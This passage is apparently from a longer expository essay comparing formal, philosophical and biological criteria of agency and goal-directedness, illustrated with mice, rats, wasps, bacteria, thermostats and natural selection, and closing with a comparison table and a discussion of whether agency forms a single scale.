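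### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed behaviour is instead of classifying systems as agents or devices. They define behaviour as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function.

In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which holds cheese. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that the mouse is perfect. They consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. It then moves towards the cheese with probability

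*e*^*β* ÷ (*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*)

where *β* measures how reliably it pursues the goal. When *β* is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the cheese.

The score uses the value of *β* that predicts the mouse best. It is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this is

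0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score measures the evidence for the goal over chance. Over ten typical choices, a score of 0.19 gives odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the goal, and a score of 0.69 gives odds of 1,024 to 1. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to happen by chance.

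The score is lower for easier goals. In a simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The score for the whole goal fell from about 38 to 19, because more routes led to the goal. When they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The simulated traveller was still heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route better than the whole goal did.

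They also prove that if behaviour can affect a later result only through an earlier one, its score for the later result can't be higher than its score for the earlier one. For example, if a squirrel's eating can affect its number of offspring only through its bodily condition, the eating must seem aimed at bodily condition at least as strongly as at offspring. A high score for offspring would therefore not be evidence that the squirrel foresees them.

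The measure compares a goal only with chance, so it favours the goal hypothesis even more than Orseau's method does. A scent-follower that always reaches the cheese gets the highest possible score. The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the animal, so two nearly identical animals can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might solve this problem.

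### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agents on intervention. It proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Someone who only observed a rock that happened to be the right size to block a pipe might conclude that it was trying to stop the water. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

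Kenton and colleagues put their mouse on ice. It chooses left or right, and three times in four it ends up where it meant to go. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and by choosing left it gets it with probability 0.3. Now suppose that someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. The probabilities are reversed, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left once it has had a chance to learn about the change.

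Two further interventions show why the mouse adapts. In one, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In the other, the experimenter removes all effects of the mouse's choice, for example by always moving it to a random square afterwards. If the mouse still adjusts to the ice, it isn't doing so for the sake of the results. It may be responding to something else, perhaps because slippery ice is also colder and the cold makes one leg stiff.

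Psychologists were already running similar experiments on animals. Contingency degradation changes what an action produces, and in Hershberger's runway, a chick that walked toward food got farther from it. But Kenton's criterion is easier to meet than the learning theorists' definition of goal-directed action, because it allows the animal to learn about the change by trial and error, whereas a devaluation test requires the animal to adjust before it has experienced the new result of its action.

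| System | Adjusts after experiencing the new results? | Adjusts before experiencing them? |
|---|---|---|
| A rat that uses a model | Yes | Yes |
| A rat that uses stored values | Yes | No |
| Most of Hershberger's chicks | No, at least within 100 trials | No |
| A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater | No | No |

A rat with a firm habit is therefore still an agent by Kenton's criterion as long as it can go on learning. The chicks were not agents with respect to walking towards food, although they would have looked like agents in an ordinary farmyard. They might have adapted with more time. The criterion applies only if the system has had a fair chance to find out about the change, and Kenton and colleagues don't say how much time a chick should get.

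Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. Engineers would design a thermostat differently if they knew it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. They also count an artificial learner together with its training as an agent. Once training ends and the policy stops changing, the policy alone usually doesn't qualify.

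MacDermott, who contributed to both papers, and his new colleagues have since criticised the earlier one. To apply Kenton's method, a researcher must label some variables as mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is, and others as ordinary events, such as where the mouse goes. The same situation can be drawn with or without the mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. The method also only determines whether an agent is present, whereas the newer measure allows for degrees.

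### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its makers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever anyone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. Block thought the machine would have no intelligence of its own, even though its replies would be as good as a person's.

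We can imagine a mechanical cat that works in the same way, with a stored movement for every possible history of sights and sounds. It would stalk mice, go round fences and avoid food that had made it ill. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as a real cat's, but nothing inside it would represent a mouse it had not yet caught.

One reply to Block's objection is that nobody could build the lookup table. Even if the cat could receive only two signals at each moment, there would be over a billion possible histories after 30 moments, and after 300 there would be more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anything that behaves well in so many situations must work out its responses in some more compact way. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence about what is inside a system. But this argument relies on practical limits, and Block's objection was about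 what intelligence is. The reply is also weak for simple animals. A digger wasp deals with far fewer situations than a conversation presents, so a short list of rules could be enough for much of what it does.

Kenton's criterion does not exclude the machine just because its list never changes. A complete list would contain histories in which the ice became more slippery, along with the right movements for them, so the mechanical cat would adapt to the change as a real cat would. We could not distinguish it from a real cat by intervening on its surroundings, and would have to look inside.

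Dennett could consistently accept that the cat has beliefs and desires in his sense, but his criterion would then identify systems that behave as though they foresee results, whether or not they do. The devaluation test is more useful for finding out how much of an animal's behaviour depends on predicted results. A stored list could pass it too, but no real rat could have inherited an entry for a particular flavour of pellet that an experimenter had spoiled.

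### What the observer brings

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* how freely an observer can assign beliefs. They treat an agent as trying to succeed at least once in the surroundings it believes it is in, and they let the observer choose both the goal and the surroundings. They prove that any system that behaves deterministically is then the best possible agent for some combination of the two. For example, if a goose keeps pulling after someone has taken the egg, an observer could assign her the belief that she will permanently lose any chance of success unless she pulls her head all the way back.

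This resembles the trivial utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does, except that the trick lies in the system's beliefs. It means that we can't distinguish agents from anything else just by showing that they can be interpreted as agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, questions whether methods like Orseau's can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank interpretations, and they doubt that the goose's kind of belief would ever help explain a real animal.

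The obvious remedy is to penalise complicated hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues consider a version in which each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its initial probability. But a program for a device can contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the program, and the odds in favour of an agent can't rise above a fixed limit, however long we watch. They also suggest penalising slow programs, which weakens this result. The observer must still decide how heavily to penalise length and running time.

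*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues against objective measures partly by using extreme cases. If a grid contains no cheese, a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering, and MacDermott's measure gives both a score of zero. This is a limit of the measure, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent. The cat that waits at an empty hole presents the same problem. For the mouse, the experimenter can solve it by putting cheese in the grid.

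The paper's more serious point, made with the example of the tennis player, is that we can describe a goal broadly or narrowly. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities. Devaluation tests, for instance, show that rats press a lever for a particular food and not simply to relieve hunger. No set of experiments can rule out every alternative description, but the same is true of any scientific hypothesis, and it doesn't make the rats' preference a matter of opinion.

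The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which two mice compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and one might bluff by walking away. Finding the best strategy becomes extremely hard as the number of choices grows. This is a good reason to distrust a measure that treats the second mouse as just part of the environment. The difficulty can make goal-directedness impractical to compute, but does not make it subjective.

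*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior decisions about how to describe the system. The paper starts from four necessary conditions for agency and argues that each requires such a decision.

- It must have a boundary. When someone explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
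- It must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, but Kenton's method may give different answers about the source depending on which variables we include.
- It must have a goal. We could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees has the goal of setting 20 degrees, so we need some rule about which goals are meaningful.
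- It must adapt. An animal that always responds to the same signal in the same way is adapting if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and say that a formal proof is still to come. The examples are convincing, and they explain several of the disagreements above, such as whether a thermostat includes its designers. But it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as the paper claims. A bird has one speed relative to the ground and another relative to the air. Both are facts, but someone who wants to know when the bird will arrive has a good reason to use the first. Similarly, a researcher who asks whether a rat can adjust without further learning has a good reason to count only the rat as it is now, and the answer then depends on the rat. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists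 have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they help us predict or explain, which is close to Dennett's original proposal.

### Selection passes the same tests

The intentional stance also works quite well on natural selection. Someone who supposes that selection "wants" water fleas to survive and "knows" that fish hunt near the surface will correctly expect the fleas to dive. Dennett thought that we can fully understand selection only in this way. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) agrees that the physical stance misses the pattern, but objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. We can predict selection just by knowing which fleas leave more offspring, whereas to predict a cat we need to know what it has seen, because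 it may be wrong about where the mouse is.

Selection also fits Kenton's criterion. If the fish moved to deeper water, fleas that stayed near the surface would leave more descendants, and after many generations most fleas would stay there. The fleas and the process that shapes them would together have changed their policy because diving had a different effect. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of answer, since they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Under the criterion, selection counts just as a designer with foresight would, because behaviour has to depend on its consequences but nothing has to predict them.

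We can still tell selection from a planner by looking at cases where prediction would help, such as crossing a valley in the adaptive landscape, which a planner could do and selection can't. If we assumed that selection aims at healthy people, we also couldn't work out that the sickle-cell allele would persist. The rule that variants become more common when they leave more offspring gives the right answer in both cases, and it also explains why water fleas dive. An observer who included such cases in Orseau's comparison would conclude that selection is a device.

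## Agency judged by how the system is organised

A mechanical cat that looked up every movement in a complete list would do as well as a real cat on tests of prediction and intervention, and natural selection also passes some of those tests. Anyone who doubts that either is an agent needs a criterion based on how a system produces its behaviour. One such criterion requires the system to have beliefs and desires. Another requires the whole creature to guide the behaviour, a third requires the system to be an individual that maintains itself, and a fourth requires its parts to serve a single end.

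### Acting on beliefs and desires

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people act when what they do is intentional under some description. Suppose a woman empties a cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea. Spilling the coffee is her action because she meant to empty the cup, even though she didn't mean to spill coffee. If someone had jogged her elbow and caused the same spill, it would not have been her action.

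In Davidson's view, when a person acts, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the movement. A person can also have a desire and a belief that fit what they do but don't cause it. A man might want exercise and believe that walking to work will provide it, yet walk only because his car has broken down. His wish for exercise had no effect on what he did, so it doesn't explain his walk.

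This account fits a rat that presses a lever because it wants a pellet and knows that pressing produces one, which is the kind of case Heyes and Dickinson designed their tests to identify. But Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs. In 1982 he discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up at the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree. A person could tell us, but it is hard to see what would settle the question for a dog. He also argued that anyone with beliefs must understand that a belief can be false, and that this understanding depends on language.

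Okasha gives such armchair arguments little weight. He thinks that if inner representations cause much of what people do, then shared ancestry and similar nervous systems make it likely that they also cause some of what other animals do. Experiments can also provide some of the evidence that Davidson sought in language about how a creature represents things. A rat that has eaten its fill of one food and then chooses the action that used to produce another must represent the two foods differently. We may never learn exactly how the rat thinks of them, but that suggests that its beliefs are less definite than ours, not that it has none.

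Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can act for reasons it has no concepts for. She emphasises that an animal's means can be separate from its ends, so it can fail, try again, and try something different for the same end. Okasha describes a possible example from Carolyn Ristau's work on piping plovers. When a predator approaches, these birds feign a broken wing, which leads it away from their young, and they adjust the display closely to its position and movements. Ristau concluded that the plovers want to lead the predator away. However, an inherited rule could produce the same adjustments, so the evidence would be more convincing if a plover tried something else when the display failed.

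Davidson also recognised a problem that arises even in human action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. The desire and belief must therefore cause the movement in the right way, which Davidson despaired of spelling out.

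### Frankfurt's spider and Burge's single cells

Harry Frankfurt thought that accounts like Davidson's focus too much on what happens before a movement. In 1978 he proposed that a person is acting if they are guiding the movement while it happens. The climber isn't guiding his fingers when they slip. Guidance needn't involve effort. A driver coasting downhill may leave the controls alone because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to step in.

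Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider, which moves its own legs when it walks. If a boy tied strings to the legs, he could make them move in the same pattern, but the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists in people, between raising an arm and having it lifted, so an account of action can't depend on abilities that spiders lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action treats the spider's walk as a low-level kind of activity, in which the spider directly controls its legs and the movements have a purpose for it.

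*Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. The question is fair for jumping spiders such as *Portia*, which can choose a route to prey they can no longer see. But it doesn't help Davidson's own position, because spiders have no language and Frankfurt could have made his point with a simpler animal.

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) argued that agency begins before perception and belief, wherever behaviour comes from the coordinated capacities of the whole organism and serves its needs. He was willing to count the swimming of a paramecium, a single cell covered in beating hairs, as agency. The whole-organism condition excludes useful processes that only a part carries out. For example, a person's pupils widen in dim light, but Frankfurt pointed out that the person does not guide this.

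Guidance accounts handle habits better than Davidson's account does. A rat that presses a lever from habit still steers its paw, whether or not it still wants the pellets. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) explains that philosophers have developed Frankfurt's idea to cover automatic and habitual actions without citing psychological causes, though it finds their versions problematic.

The greylag goose is a harder case. If nothing can correct her pull once she has begun rolling an egg back to the nest, she doesn't seem to guide it. Yet people can't correct a fast throw halfway through either, and throwing is certainly something they do. It may be better to look for guidance across her repeated attempts, since she tries again if the egg is still outside the nest.

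The main objection is that too many systems may count as guiding themselves. If a swimming cell does, it is not obvious why a thermostat doesn't, since a thermostat also corrects the temperature when it drifts. Frankfurt and Burge can reply that a thermostat isn't a creature, but then they need an account of what makes something a creature. The philosopher Fulda places bacteria between machines and thinkers. He considers their behaviour too adaptive for mere machines, but not responsive to reasons in the open-ended way a thinker's is. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer. But an opportunity has to be an opportunity for someone, so Fulda also needs an account of what makes something a creature.

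### An individual with norms of its own

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "action" and "goal" that are no clearer than "agent". They propose three conditions for agency instead.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its own chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together.

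An agent must also be the active source of its dealings with its surroundings, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. It can't depend on who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a power to change the conditions of the interaction. With *S* for the agent's state and *E* for the state of its surroundings, they write, in slightly simplified notation:

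d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

In the first two equations, each side affects the other under a set of conditions *Q*, so the relation is symmetric. The third equation adds an asymmetry because the agent's state changes some of those conditions, *p*, for a limited time. When the diver pushes off, she changes *p* from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down.

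Finally, an agent's activity must be subject to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail, as when a cell fails to keep itself going. Planets don't meet this condition because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm has to come from the system's own organisation, not from a designer or an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? |
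|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because nothing in it makes or repairs it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax, but it doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't adjust how it draws on wax or air when either runs short.

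In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups and human-machine systems can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary.

Their best example, a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, is weaker than it seems. *E. coli* can swim towards a chemical that is no use to it, as Adler's mutants did with galactose. Swimming towards serine usually helps the cell, but selection on its ancestors set this target, not the cell's present need for food, so it is debatable whether the norm is the cell's own.

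Reproduction causes a more general difficulty. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer anaemia, internal bleeding and liver damage, and die soon afterwards. Males kept away from females live longer. If a male's norms come from whatever keeps him alive, he violates them by mating. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a body contains other self-sustaining networks, such as patterns of brain activity, with norms of their own. But if any self-sustaining pattern can supply a norm, it becomes hard for behaviour to violate all of them.

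### One end for all the parts

Okasha's criterion suits reproduction better, because the end it refers to is fitness. He holds that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose. A person has this unity if their goals mostly fit together and their actions mostly further those goals. If someone's goals and actions conflict badly enough, we can no longer say what they want. Similarly, an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. The fruit flies whose X chromosome destroys sperm carrying a Y lack this unity in one respect, since the trait benefits the chromosome and not the fly.

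Parasites can also undermine the unity of an animal's goals. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant, so the ant seems to be pursuing two incompatible goals.

Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. Such a gene could spread, although selection would favour other genes in the mouse that suppress it. When a rat kills malformed pups, we can say that she is saving resources for healthy ones, but we couldn't explain the mouse's killing by anything she "wants", because it reduces the number of her surviving offspring.

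The criterion is more modest than its rivals, since Okasha uses it only to decide when it helps to describe an organism *as if* it were an agent. It would have two weaknesses as an account of real agency. People with conflicting desires can still act, as when someone who wants both to smoke and to quit lights a cigarette. The infected ant also moves its own legs when it climbs, so Frankfurt's criterion would probably count the climb as the ant's action even though it serves the fluke.

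*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* treats the weighing of competing goals as the mark of an agent. Suppose an organism's behaviour is a function of its sensory inputs, *B* = *f*(*Γ*). If natural selection has fixed *f*, selection has in effect determined in advance what the organism will do, and the organism causes its behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. Agency therefore begins when inherited goals leave a choice open and the individual has to settle it, as it might when choosing a mate.

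This account explains why a conflict of goals can be a sign of agency rather than a threat to it. But its argument that fixed rules can't cover such cases is weak. The argument relies on a proof that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. The proof shows that no algorithm can find the best policy for every such problem, but an animal facing one could still be following a simple rule that works well enough. The paper also applies its model to bacteria, which makes it hard to tell deliberation from random tumbling.

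### Is every organism an agent?

Some biologists think agency is part of being alive. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, write that "there is no life without agency". They count activity inside the body as agency, as well as behaviour. For example, cells transfer energy using a molecule called ATP, and a resting person breaks down and rebuilds about 1.7 kilograms of it an hour. Cells also change the mixture of fats in their membranes to keep them fluid. Rosslenbroich and colleagues describe five levels of agency, from these basic life processes, through development and directed behaviour, to the pursuit of goals conceived in advance.

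DiFrisco and Gawne argue that this approach has not produced a research programme. In their view, an organism's behaviour is goal-directed either because past selection favoured it or because the organism mentally represents a goal, which only some animals do. They see no further property shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that biologists would need agency to explain. If we say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing, we can't predict when healing will fail or work out which molecules to test. Biologists can do both by studying feedback and signalling between cells.

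They also doubt that the "whole organism" causes anything in a testable way. A mammal's daily rhythm seems to belong to the whole animal, but researchers found, by interfering with parts, that a small group of neurons largely controls it. Researchers can't alter an entire animal while leaving its parts alone, so no experiment can separate the influence of the whole from that of the parts. This is a problem for Burge, and for Barandiaran and colleagues, who require regulation to come from the organisation as a whole and not from a central controller.

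In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco calls agency a psychological concept and warns that extending it to all of biology suggests a hidden self-awareness. He and Gawne point out that people readily see minds where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, most people who watched a short film of moving triangles and a circle described the shapes as chasing or helping one another.

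In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that DiFrisco and Gawne are attacking a very broad target. He thinks agency can be real even though ordinary mechanisms produce it, just as freezing is a real change although it results from the behaviour of molecules. Ball is right that a mechanism for something doesn't make it unreal. But some researchers do hold the view that DiFrisco and Gawne criticise. Rosslenbroich and colleagues set agency apart from causal explanation and deny that it reduces to molecular processes.

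Much of the dispute disappears if we distinguish using "agent" to classify systems from using it to explain how they work. Barandiaran and colleagues use it to classify, and a classification can be accurate without explaining anything, just as "predator" is a useful term although it doesn't explain how cats catch mice. DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is strongest against anyone who offers agency as the cause of healing or growth. Bourrat and Barron (2026) defend a more limited use in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, noting that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

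### Changing rules and anticipation

Two recent proposals try to make agency measurable. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*. The simplest systems react without memory. Others have an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but they follow a fixed rule *T*. In a third class, the rule itself changes with what the system has done. Leaving out random noise, its behaviour follows

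*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ)

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

where *G* determines how each response alters the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only systems in this class can be agents, though membership doesn't guarantee agency. Their own example is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity, which few people would call an agent.

It can be hard to say which class a system belongs to. *G* is itself a fixed rule, so we could call *T* part of the system's memory and move the system down a class. In *E. coli*, for example, methylation adjusts the receptors' responses based on their past activity, which we could describe as either a changing rule or a memory that works by a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because they want agency to be a property of the system. But their method also requires someone to decide what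 counts as the rule.

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that people often conflate. A system has autonomy if it rebuilds the structures that keep it working, and goal-directedness if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It has agency if its own organisation lets it adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. It is open-ended if it can remake its own norms and its ways of sensing and acting.

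Anticipation can involve much less than foresight. *E. coli* prepares to digest maltose before it reaches any. If this counts as anticipation, a pseudo-consequentialist can be an agent. If it doesn't, López-Díaz and Gershenson need a way to distinguish an organism that represents a possible future from one that inherited a well-timed response.

### Seven systems, six criteria

The table below applies the main criteria to seven systems. It excludes each system's designers and ancestors, except that natural selection has to include the population it acts on. "Prediction" means Dennett's intentional stance, and "intervention" means Kenton's criterion.

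| System | Prediction | Intervention | Beliefs and desires | Guidance | Self-maintenance | Unity of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Digger wasp | Disputed | Disputed | No evidence | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Rat acting from habit | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
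| Rat acting for an outcome | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caching jay | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Disputed | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The prediction column has the most disputed cells because the intentional stance can predict well in some situations and badly in others. A short rule predicts what a thermostat or a bacterium will do about as well as attributing wants to it does. The stance correctly predicts that an *Ammophila* wasp will bring more food to a larger larva, but not that a wasp will inspect the same burrow forty times. It predicts the habitual rat's behaviour until the pellets make the rat ill. It predicted where Raby's jays would cache but not what Amodio's would do, and a simple learning model can also explain Raby's results. It predicts that selection will make water fleas dive, but not that selection will preserve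 a disease.

The wasp is the only disputed case under the intervention criterion. Some wasps stopped making the extra visit to the burrow after a few failures, but others continued until the experiment ended. Moving the prey may also be a poor test, because it doesn't clearly change what the visit achieves.

Whether the rat acting for an outcome has beliefs and desires depends on whether we accept Davidson's view that both require language. If we don't, the rat counts as having them, because it meets Heyes and Dickinson's tests. The jay's case would still be open, because what it learned when recovering earlier caches might explain its caching without any belief about tomorrow.

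The bacterium guides itself if Burge is right that a whole cell's coordinated swimming counts as guidance. Someone who thinks guidance requires more than an inherited response will disagree.

The bacterium's self-maintenance is in doubt because its targets don't depend on its present needs, and the wasp's because the crickets she drags home feed her young, not her. The habitual rat keeps pressing for food that now makes it ill, which does little to maintain the rat. But Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a habit can be a self-sustaining network with its own norms, in which case the pressing helps sustain the habit.

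Okasha proposed unity, meaning that a system's parts all serve one end, as a condition for treating evolved organisms as agents. A thermostat has this unity, but its designers chose the end its parts serve, so unity alone doesn't make a system an agent.

### One scale or several?

Some accounts of agency suggest that all these systems could be arranged on a single scale. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) summarises a range of concepts that Okasha has set out. At one end, an agent is anything whose activity has an internal source. At the other, its activity must express a prior intention, and the concepts in between require some kind of norm. The five levels that Rosslenbroich and colleagues describe also suggest such a scale.

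The table doesn't fit the idea that agency is a single quantity and each criterion a threshold on it, because any system that reached one threshold would then reach every lower one. The bacterium has unity of purpose but fails the intervention test, and the reverse is true of natural selection. Even if natural selection isn't a serious candidate for agency, the same problem arises with an ant that has a liver fluke. The ant can learn from the results of its actions, which the bacterium can't, but its behaviour doesn't serve a single end.

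A system can therefore have some of these properties without the others, and each can vary by degree. Creatures may differ in how much of a movement they can correct, how distant an outcome they can represent, and how much their genes conflict. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly arrange their four properties in a partial order, in which some forms of organisation include others but some pairs can't be ranked.

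DiFrisco and Gawne object to explaining the evolution of minds by saying that bacteria already had a lesser degree of agency. They compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly slightly, which is false and would not explain how flight evolved. Biologists can avoid this mistake by studying the evolution of guidance, learning and foresight separately, just as they can trace how feathers and wings developed without assuming that every stage involved some flight. These properties can also change separately within one animal's life. When a rat's lever-pressing turns from a goal-directed action into a habit, it no longer depends on what the rat wants, but the rat still guides its paw and can still learn from what happens next.
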